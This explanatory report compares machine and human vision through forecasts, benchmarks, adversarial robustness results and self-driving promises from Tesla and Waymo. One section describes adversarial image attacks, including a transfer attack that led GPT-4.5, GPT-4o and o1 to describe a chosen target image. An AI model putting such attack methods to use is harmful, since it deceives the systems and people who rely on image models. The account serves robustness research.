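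Much of the ObjectNet gap has since closed. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions instead of ImageNet's labels. CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. On ObjectNet the older network scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%. On Recht's new pictures they scored 64.3% and 70.1%, so CLIP's drop from the original test was about half as large.

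Label errors have also become less of a problem, at least for those who use the corrected labels. By 2022 the best models were right more than 97% of the time when any valid label counted. A human reviewer found that nearly half of their remaining "mistakes" were acceptable answers and about 40% were plainly wrong. Shankar's human scores are older than all these models, and the human lead of 10 or 11 points on new pictures of objects has probably shrunk a good deal, though measuring it again would take another year of labelling.

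### Forecasts that were too cautious

Karpathy had done a similar exercise in 2011 with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as birds and cats. The best program at the time got about 80% of them right. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, he reported labelling 400 of the pictures himself and scoring about 94%. He guessed that it would be hard for programs to go above 80%, but that improvements might be possible up to "about 85-90%".

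By September 2014 he put the best networks at about 92%. In 2015 he added a note to the old post saying his prediction had been "way off", because the best score was now 95%, higher than his own score. He had expected the error rate to halve at best, from 20% to 10%, but within about four years it had fallen to 5%.

His reasoning was sensible for the methods he could see. He had looked up the training pictures most similar to each test picture and concluded that the training set was too small to contain examples of everything in the test. That is a serious limit for a program that compares small patches of pictures, as the best one then did. A deep network can do more with the same examples. He also hedged, writing that the upper figure depended on how wrong he was about the lack of training data. He gave no date, but a ceiling doesn't need one to be proved wrong, since the first system to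 pass it settles the matter. (Without a date, though, nothing could ever have proved him right.)

His better-known forecast, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), is an essay from October 2012, the autumn of AlexNet's victory. It discusses a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a set of scales while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, infer the scales from a few white pixels and the man's pose, know that pressing on scales raises the reading, realise that the man can't see the foot, and guess how he will feel about the number. The best programs of the time assigned single labels to pictures or drew boxes around objects. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" by comparison and wrote that "we are very, very far and this depresses me".

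Vision-language models now routinely explain jokes like this one. This photograph is a poor test, though, because Karpathy's explanation has been on the web since 2012 and a model may have been trained on it. Eversberg returned to the same challenge in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (2024).

Whether the essay was wrong depends on what "very, very far" meant, and Karpathy never said how many years he had in mind. A decade or so may have been very far for a student hoping to work on the problem. His reasons are easier to judge. He doubted that large amounts of images, video and text, along with a few more training tricks, would be enough. He found it "seemingly inescapable" that machines might need bodies and years of experience in the world. He was too pessimistic on this point, since models that can explain such pictures learned mostly from images and text, without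 living in the world. But he also predicted that getting the right training data in the right form would be as central a problem as the inference itself. That prediction has held up well, and the captions used to train CLIP are a good example.

The popular forecast from this period is in the xkcd cartoon *Tasks*, published on 24 September 2014. A programmer says she needs a few hours to make an app check whether a photograph was taken in a national park. Asked to make it check whether the photograph shows a bird, she answers, "I'll need a research team and five years." The cartoon's hidden caption repeats the legend about Minsky's summer project.

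About a month later the photo-sharing company Flickr put up a website that did both. Its engineers wrote in the announcement, *Introducing*, that they already had the technology. They had been working for "the last year or so" on a deep network to recognise more than 1,000 kinds of things, and it did well on birds. The network turned each photograph into a short list of numbers, which a separate classifier for each kind of thing used to decide whether the photograph showed it. The company remarked that the bird checker "took us less than 5 years to build" and still had room for improvement, as quoted in *1425*, a page about the cartoon on the fan site explain xkcd.

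Flickr had a research team that had started well before the cartoon came out, so its success a month later doesn't mean the job took one month. The programmer was also estimating how long the job would take her from scratch, not when anyone would first manage it. Even so, five years was too long by then, because AlexNet had demonstrated the method two years earlier and ImageNet supplied the labelled birds. By 2016 a developer could rent image recognition from Google. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, says the bird check went from "PhD-level to trivially easy".

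The cartoon also set no standard of accuracy. One visitor to the fan site complained that Flickr's checker was not very good at recognising Big Bird from *Sesame Street*, though it is debatable whether that counts as a mistake.

### The gelato bet

The day before the cartoon appeared, Alexei Efros, a vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a bet with his colleague Jitendra Malik about R-CNN, a system Malik had helped to invent. R-CNN detects objects by picking out regions of a picture that might contain one and running each region through a convolutional network. Its inventors trained the network on ImageNet's labelled photographs, then adjusted it on the much smaller set of Pascal VOC, a detection benchmark with 20 kinds of objects. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) reported a score of 54% on the 2010 edition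 of Pascal, where a carefully tuned older method scored 33%.

Efros was surprised that ImageNet helped, because its categories were so different from Pascal's. He wondered whether the network needed the labels or had simply benefited from seeing more pictures. He bet Malik that by 23 September 2015 a method would match or beat R-CNN on Pascal detection without any extra human annotations, such as ImageNet's labels. If one did, Malik would buy him a gelato. Efros reproduces the terms in the slides for a talk, *"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later* (Efros, 2023).

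This was the easiest forecast of these years to judge, because it named a task, a system to beat, a resource that could not be used and a deadline. But it didn't say which year's edition of Pascal would count, or whether a challenger could combine label-free training with a better detector than R-CNN's. It also gave no probability. The stake was only a gelato, and Efros may have accepted the bet even if he thought his chances were well below even, because he wanted people to work on the question.

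His own group was among those who tried. Doersch (2015), working with Efros and Abhinav Gupta, cut two patches from the same photograph and trained a network to predict where the second lay relative to the first. The positions of the cuts give the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything, but the network can hardly do well without learning, for example, that a cat's ears sit above its eyes. When used inside R-CNN, this network did much better than one that started from random values, and it set a record among methods that used only Pascal's labels.

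It wasn't enough to meet the deadline, and Efros wrote in his slides, "Of course, I lost the bet". Unlike the other forecasts from these years, his gave too early a date, but the idea behind it was sound. Four papers on learning from unlabelled pictures appeared at a leading vision conference in late 2015. In November 2019, four years after the deadline, Kaiming He and colleagues, by then at Facebook, reported that a network trained without labels beat one trained on ImageNet's labels at Pascal detection. The bet's exact terms may have been met sooner, because R-CNN's score was a fixed target and detectors kept improving.

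## Machine and human vision compared in controlled tests, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, most comparisons of people and machines had stopped using a fixed list of categories like ImageNet's. Researchers now mostly test vision-language models, which they can ask about whatever people find easy. The results depend heavily on the questions. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97% on one test of tasks people find easy and 54% on another, while people scored a little over 90% on both. A forecaster who relied on the first test would expect human-level vision much sooner than one who relied on the second.

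### Right once and right every time

The 97% comes from Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout but need the same skill. The questions in 79 families come with images. One such question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each original question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and typically took about a minute on a visual one. The researchers gave each of 18 models every question six times, without search or other tools.

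The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when all sixteen attempts at a family, four at each question, had to be right. The researchers calculated the stricter score from the six answers to each question:

1. They counted how many of the six answers were right.
2. They worked out the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. There are 15 ways to draw four from six. If all six answers are right, the chance is 1. If five are right, only 5 of the 15 draws avoid the wrong one, so the chance is 1/3. If four are right it is 1/15, and with three or fewer it is zero.
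3. They multiplied the chances for the four questions in the family.
4. They averaged the results over the 136 families.

For example, a model that gets one of its 24 answers to a family wrong is 96% accurate but scores 1/3 for the family. If it gets one answer wrong on each of the four questions, it is 83% accurate and scores 1/81.

| Model | One attempt | All sixteen attempts | All sixteen, vision families only |
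|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

A model can lose points on this measure because its answers vary or because it makes the same mistake every time. Across the 18 models, each fault accounted for roughly half of the lost points. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost points almost entirely through repeated mistakes. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times, so trying again hardly ever helped. It repeatedly failed about 11 of the 544 questions. These were spread over about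 ten families, which is enough to explain the 7.6% of families it lost.

Each person had only one attempt at a question, and people got 90.8% of the originals right. Getting all sixteen attempts right requires getting the first one right, so people could not have averaged more than 90.8% on the stricter measure unless practice helped them. If each attempt carried an independent 9.2% chance of a slip, they would have got all sixteen right only 21% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the stricter measure, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, so it is at least about level with the people in the study and probably well ahead. But these scores cover all subjects, including text questions on which people make clerical slips. On one candidate question, three of the four people left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

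People and models also differed in which subjects they did best on. People scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) before the researchers removed the questions that people often got wrong. The 18 models on average scored highest on mathematics (98%) and lowest on vision (83%). The two groups' scores come from different sets of questions, so only the order of subjects is comparable. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

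Most of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path, which accounted for 31% of all wrong answers. Miscounting accounted for another 23%, and more than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. The models also made mistakes with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. An AI model assigned these causes after reading one failed answer for each question a tested model got wrong. A second AI model chose the same cause 84% of the time.

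Reasoning for longer before answering improved vision scores only slightly. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its sixteen-attempt score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A likely explanation is that a model can correct a calculation error by rechecking its steps, but more reasoning cannot recover a detail it never extracted from the picture.

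New models have improved vision much more. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4% on vision families, up from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests on which people are still far ahead

*HumanSightBench*, from a group at ByteDance, also dates from November 2026. It has 2,876 short-answer questions about images. A question was included only if three adults had each answered it correctly on their own within a minute. They could zoom in on the image but not edit it. Eight models had three attempts at each question and got credit if any attempt was correct. Even with three attempts, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max solved 63.9%. The models tested did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini or Claude model.

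GPT-6 Astra solved 90% of the questions about recognising shapes but only 27.5% of the 131 counting questions, which was still the best counting score. Four of the models read a misspelled word in a comic's speech bubble, "cirto", as "Grito", the Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. They apparently substituted a word that usually appears in such a bubble. All four also mistook a panda formed by zigzag stripes for a cat, tiger or fox.

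Some of the questions are harder than the name suggests. One is to count the rings in a picture that are exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, so a person would have to count nearly two a second to finish within a minute, which makes this a poor example of something people see at a glance. The models were far off, with answers from 16 to 171.

The 54% in the opening comparison comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested models and people on things that a picture or video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stopped running after a bus. They answered 288 questions about images and 234 about videos in their own words, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion set by the question's author. Twenty people scored 93.1%, and they got 85.7% right even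 on the 63 questions where they said they were unsure. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. It scored 6.6% without the pictures and videos, so guessing from the wording does not explain its result.

Scale Labs has since added Gemini 4 Argon to its leaderboard for the test, at 55.4%. This is a tie because each score has a margin of about four points.

Part of the gap comes from how the models receive the material. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on the videos when the researchers gave it up to 500 frames of each instead of 10. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.8% to 51.3% when it could work as an agent, for example by cropping and re-examining parts of an image. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% with a similar set-up. Re-examining the images corrected many missed cues and misidentified objects. But it corrected almost none of the errors in which models took two things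 that overlap in the flat picture to be touching or lined up in space, since zooming in does not restore depth.

A model's place in the ranking is a poor predictor of how well it does on any particular skill. GPT-6 Astra scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 overall, but on questions about whether someone could physically reach something, it scored 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%.

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test from January 2026, has simpler content. Its 388 puzzles are based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and involve tasks such as following a tangled line to its end, finding the matching shadow or spotting the odd pattern out. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best of 11 leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. In a small pilot study with children, Gemini 3 Pro also scored well below six-year-olds.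 On the tangled lines, adults scored 89.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the models lose information by working in words. A path through a tangle of lines has no name, so it is hard to describe, but a child can trace it with a finger. They therefore had image generators draw the solution on the picture instead of describing it. This looked promising for following lines and spotting differences, though the generators were not reliable.

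Those results are nearly a year old, and newer models are much better at this kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the 25 line-tracing questions in *HumanSightBench*, and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. The puzzles and scoring differ from January's, so the 84% can't be compared directly with the adults' 89.5%, but these models now seem able to trace lines.

### How choosing hard questions widens the gap

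GPT-6 Astra took three of these tests, all made of questions that people were supposed to find easy, and its scores were far apart.

| Test | What counts as right | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | One attempt | 90.8% | 96.8% |
| HumanSightBench | Any of three attempts | No overall score; three adults solved every item | 65.6% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | One attempt | 93.1% | 53.6% |

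The tests cover different skills, which explains some of the spread, but the results also depend on how researchers chose the questions. A model and a group of people could each answer 98% of 10,000 everyday questions correctly but miss different ones. A researcher who kept only the questions that the model missed and the people got right would have about 200 left. On those, people would score 100% and the model would score zero, although the two were equally accurate on the full set.

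Humanity's First Exam used a much milder filter than this. The researchers put each candidate question to five models four times and kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a question would have a 64% chance of passing (1 − 0.95²⁰), and with a 1% chance of error it would have an 18% chance. The filter therefore favours harder questions, but no model has to fail them consistently. Of the 18 models in the final results, 16 came out after the questions were finished, so the filter did not select for their mistakes. But models share weaknesses. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models had little trouble with the other three.

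The ByteDance group removed questions that models answered too easily, but it doesn't say which models it used, where it set the threshold or how many questions it dropped. Without those details, nobody can calculate an error rate for ordinary use from the 65.6%, and the group warns against reading the scores that way.

How the questions were selected probably raised the human score in Humanity's Sixth Sense. Reviewers rejected 85% of the 3,466 questions that annotators submitted, including those on which people disagreed about the answer. Removing disputed questions makes sense for a test that needs correct answers, but people read many everyday scenes differently, so the 93.1% score overstates how often two people would give the same account of one.

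Selection exaggerates these gaps, but it cannot have created them all. On 62% of the counting questions, three adults found the answer within a minute and every model got it wrong three times, so the models failed at something people can do. That was before the ByteDance group added its latest results for GPT-6 Astra. The selected tests do not measure how often a user would run into such a failure.

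### Pictures that nobody chose because models fail

One way to avoid this bias is to choose pictures for what they show, without regard to how models handle them. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) did this with 200 images in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*. They drew 100 at random from MS-COCO, a standard collection of mostly simple photographs. Research assistants picked the other 100 from films, looking for scenes that require understanding how people behave towards each other.

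Twenty online workers described each image, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the standard for that image. The researchers then compared the other human descriptions, and those of nine models dating from 2017 to 2025, with this standard. They used a language model to convert each description into a vector of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, and scored it by how closely its vector pointed in the same direction as the standard's. These scores agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with one another.

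The four older models, from 2017 to 2022, matched the lowest-ranked human descriptions on the simple photographs but fell well below them on the film scenes. For a picture of a boy yelping as a nurse vaccinates him, the 2017 model produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." The five newer models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the top-ranked human descriptions on both sets. Their training data may have included the films, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 pictures of their own that had never been online. The newer models did about as well on these as on the earlier sets.

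The newer models had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing objects, but they still differed from people in one way. When the researchers covered a third of an image at a time, the part whose loss most changed a model's description was sometimes not the part that mattered most to people. This mismatch affected the quality of the descriptions less than any other type of error.

Gemini 3 described film scenes about as well as the best human describers, but the same generation of models did very badly on the children's puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro solved half the puzzles that adults found easy. Selection may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked the models to describe a scene in one sentence and leave out objects that didn't help to explain it. A model can describe a crowd very well in one sentence without being able to count the people in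 it, and the researchers warn that their results do not show human-level performance on all perceptual tasks.

*Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans* compares more than 350 image, video and language models with people's judgements and brain responses to short videos of people interacting. Many of the vision models predicted responses to visual features as accurately as the noise in the human data allowed, but gaps remained for the social content. Social understanding was also the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

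Another kind of test measures whether people can tell a machine's answers from a person's, rather than how accurate the answers are. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran such tests on three language tasks, including image captioning, and three vision tasks: detecting objects, estimating colours and predicting where people look. They collected captions for 1,000 images from 229 people and five models, then showed them to judges one at a time. In an early version of the study, the judges recognised human captions as human 67% of the time and machine captions as machine-made 46% of the time. The average of the two rates is about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The project later grew to 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges.

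Passing for human is an easier standard than seeing as well as a human. OFA, one of the models that was good at fooling the caption judges, was also among the older models in Murlidaran and Eckstein's comparison, where it did worse on the film scenes than the lowest-ranked people. Zhang and colleagues found that success at imitation was almost unrelated to standard accuracy scores. Simple computer programs trained to distinguish human from machine output did so better than the human judges.

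The success of the imitation also depended on who chose the questions. Judges who read finished conversations often took a chatbot for a person, but when judges could put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 side by side, they identified the machine every time. They could probe for weak spots, much as researchers collect questions that models fail.

### Naming objects and measuring them

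All these tests accept answers in words, but many uses of vision need an outline, a box or a distance. Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested general models on such outputs by breaking each task into questions with short answers. To find an object, for example, they divided the picture into a grid, asked the models which cells contained part of it, threw away the others and repeated the process on what was left. To judge depth, they asked which of two small regions was closer to the camera, then combined many answers into a ranking.

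None of the general models came close to the best specialised system on any task. They did better at tasks that depend on knowing what something is than at those that depend on its shape or distance. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so today's would probably score higher. Specialised software can measure depth in a photograph more finely than a person can, so a general model could score below it and still match people.

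### Deliberately misleading images

An adversarial image is an extreme case of a selected question, because someone computes it to make a model fail. The attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the model towards a wrong answer, then changes all the pixels at once. A person usually notices nothing or sees faint noise.

The standard measure of resistance to adversarial attacks uses CIFAR-10, the benchmark of tiny pictures that Karpathy once labelled by hand. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Forecasters in 2021 had to predict how accurate the best model would be under this attack. The main defence is to generate such attacks during training and teach the model to classify the altered pictures correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer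 and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% accuracy with this defence, a record at the time. The best models were close to 100% accurate on unaltered pictures.

They also estimated, from a small experiment, that people would get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some attacks had changed a tiny picture so much that it no longer clearly showed the original object. By that estimate, machines trailed people by about 16 points, and 100% was an unreasonable target for either. The projections suggested that larger models and more training data would also level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take far more resources than was practical.

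General models were vulnerable too. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that several open image models processed each one much like a different, target picture. They showed the results to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, whose inner workings they could not see. More than 90% of the time, the model described something close to the target picture. The changes were up to twice as large as the CIFAR-10 experiment allowed, but a person would still recognise the original. OpenAI has since replaced those models. Of the comparisons with people described above, only the small CIFAR-10 experiment included deliberately misleading images, so a model could match people on all the others and still be easy to fool on purpose.

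## Driving and radiology: forecasts tested by systems in use

Driving and reading medical scans both depend heavily on sight, and since 2015 well-known people have given dates by which machines would take over each job. Most of those dates have passed. Companies and hospitals now use such systems every day, so anyone can compare the forecasts with results on roads and in clinics as well as test scores. But a driverless taxi service also needs permits, vehicles and money, so a missed date may have little to do with vision.

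### Eight promises about driving

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was two years away from a car that could drive itself on any road in any conditions. Within three weeks he added that by about 2018 an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York.

The table lists these with six other promises. Musk's come from Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*; Fortune (2022); CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking*; Fortune (2019); and CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026). Ford and Google's sister company, Waymo, announced their own. Most of the outcomes come from Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and Waymo's latest count of service areas comes from Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations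 of its self-driving cars*.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome | Needed besides perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | A car that drives itself on any road in any conditions, in two years | Missed; no company claimed to have one at the start of 2026 | Planning around other drivers, legal approval |
| Musk, January 2016 | Summoning a car from across the country, in about two years | Missed | Charging with nobody on board, approval in every state on the way |
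| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing service using cars without steering wheels, by 2021 | Missed; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 | Years of funding |
| Musk, 2017 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of the year | Missed | Planning, but little else |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis in the first two years of production | About 1,500 by May 2025 | Factories, passengers, money |
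| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Teslas ready to drive themselves by mid-2020 | Missed | A fast enough computer in every car, legal approval |
| Musk, July 2025 | Autonomous rides for probably half the US population by the end of the year | Missed; Austin only, with an employee in the front seat | Permits, a far larger fleet |
| Waymo, 2025 | Five more US cities during 2026, making ten | 13 service areas by November 2026 | Permits, vehicles, depots |

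The trip from Los Angeles to New York is the most informative of Musk's missed forecasts, because it required little besides the ability to drive. Tesla could have kept a safety driver in the seat, waited for good weather and tried as often as it liked. More than five years after the deadline, CleanTechnica noted that the cars still could not make the trip. The July 2025 promise to reach half the US population in five months depended on much more than driving ability, because even a car with perfect sight would have needed permits in many more cities.

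Waymo's 2018 announcement of "up to 20,000" cars was worded so loosely that it could hardly fail, since 1,500 cars would satisfy it. Waymo's promise of five new cities was easier to check. It was also easier to keep, because it covered a single year and Waymo had just opened in two cities as promised.

Musk's missed forecasts are famous, and famous forecasts are a poor sample. Hudson Labs (2026), which sells research to investors, compiled a more systematic list of 151 public predictions Musk has made about Tesla since February 2019, with the deadline and result of each. Brooks reprints a 2017 chart of 20 forecasts by industry executives. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those 18 had come true, even late. But the executives were watching the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors, so one shared mistake could have caused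 all 18 misses, which makes them much weaker evidence than 18 independent misses would be.

### Tesla's camera-only taxis

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and have no lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo uses. The service opened in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. According to Brooks, Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. That month Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year, but in November he said it would only double.

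In 2026 Tesla began removing the human supervisors from its robotaxis. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. Tesla's count of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In one week in October, its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's. But Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles each week nationwide, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

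In November Tesla started carrying passengers in Dallas in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel. 凤凰网's *特斯拉更新Robotaxi应急方案* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports that individuals could now order one for $29,990, but freeway rides were not yet generally open to passengers.

Tesla built a driverless service about six years later than Musk had forecast, and it differs from the product he described in April 2019, when he said that every Tesla then in production already had the equipment to drive itself and needed only new software. In December 2026 he told shareholders that HW3, the computer Tesla had introduced in spring 2019 and fitted in roughly 4 million cars, has a hardware fault. The chip reads its memory at one eighth of the speed of its successor, while the designers had intended about a third, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. This fault may partly explain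 the missed forecast.

A million miles is too few to show how safe the cars are. Suppose human drivers on the same streets have three injury crashes per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering a million miles without an injury crash, so even that record would barely distinguish the cars from human drivers. *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk* quotes Tesla as saying that full autonomy depends on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, "demonstrated by billions of miles of experience".

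### Waymo's crashes and closed lanes

Waymo has far more data. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the rate assumed above, people would have about 810 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 146, a difference much too large to be chance. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably over this distance. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce only about three.

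Fewer crashes do not prove that a Waymo car sees better than a human driver. The car is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it could see less well than an alert driver and still crash much less often than the average one.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly entered active freeway construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second such halt of the year. The cars could still use ordinary streets.

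Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). In November it recalled 4,488 after its robotaxis entered closed lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, found no final fix in the company's filing.

Waymo said nobody was hurt, so these incidents don't add to its count of injury crashes. Its cars can have a much better injury record than human drivers and still make a dangerous mistake that most people would avoid.

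A car may enter a closed lane because it failed to detect the cones, or because it detected them but misjudged which lane they closed. The second seems more likely, since Waymo's cars routinely pass cones on city streets. Likewise, a car that tries to go around patrol cars has presumably detected them. If so, the problem is mainly understanding and planning.

### What lidar, maps and remote staff add

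A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light takes one microsecond to reach an object 150 metres away and come back. A camera doesn't record distance, so software has to infer it from cues such as how large an object looks or how it shifts between views. Lidar can also detect a solid object in the road even when software can't identify it.

Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they have detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so they have less to work out from their sensors. The company's injury record is therefore good evidence that this combination can drive safely in places Waymo has chosen and mapped, but weak evidence that a machine can understand a street from images as well as a person can.

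An equally long and safe record from Tesla would be stronger evidence about computer vision, since its cars have to judge distances from images, as drivers do. A bad record would be harder to interpret, because a car with excellent vision can still plan badly. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo has called the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into a self-driving one a "false summit". Such a system can seem almost finished when it is not, because a person at the wheel is there to catch its rare mistakes.

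Remote staff also help Waymo's cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a human to confirm first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Brooks writes that people believe remote staff step in every few miles, though the companies do not publish the figure. Humans may therefore be doing some of the perception in miles described as driverless.

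One of his own encounters shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In November 2025 a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on the steep street outside his house when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. He walked straight at it until it backed up, and had to do so twice more. He says the car had not seen the delivery driver, which would be a failure of perception. But he also thinks any human driver would have understood that the truck was staying put and would have turned round, a judgment that requires more than perception.

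### Brooks's public scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it in public every year since. He adds comments beside the original wording without changing it. Most entries predict that something will not happen before a given year, and a few also give a year by which it will.

Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked, even within part of a major US city, before 2032. At the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still did not count his prediction as met, because humans were helping the cars, and he has a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. His objection is reasonable, since the promise was a taxi without human labour,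 but a passenger would probably say that he had been too pessimistic.

A "no earlier than" forecast is also lenient, because it is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. "No earlier than 2032" is right if the event happens in 2032, in 2060 or never. Brooks sometimes judges himself more strictly. He wrote in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. That has held, but he marks himself down as far too optimistic because the share was still only about 10% in late 2025.

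Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In January 2026 Waymo served five, and Brooks calculated that it would have to double that number that year and then quintuple it in 2027 to prove him wrong. By November Waymo had 13 service areas, so it would have to nearly quadruple that number to reach 50. In a later post Brooks finished grading every prediction dated before 2030, so he settled some of them early.

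In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxis without steering wheels were "years away from any realistic deployment", but within eleven months they were carrying passengers in Dallas. His annual updates are still unusually useful, because readers can check his misses as easily as his successes and can disagree with his grades.

### Hinton's five years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, as quoted in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). He acknowledged that it might take ten. He did not specify a type of scan or a group of radiologists, so in 2021 there was no agreed way to tell whether he had been right.

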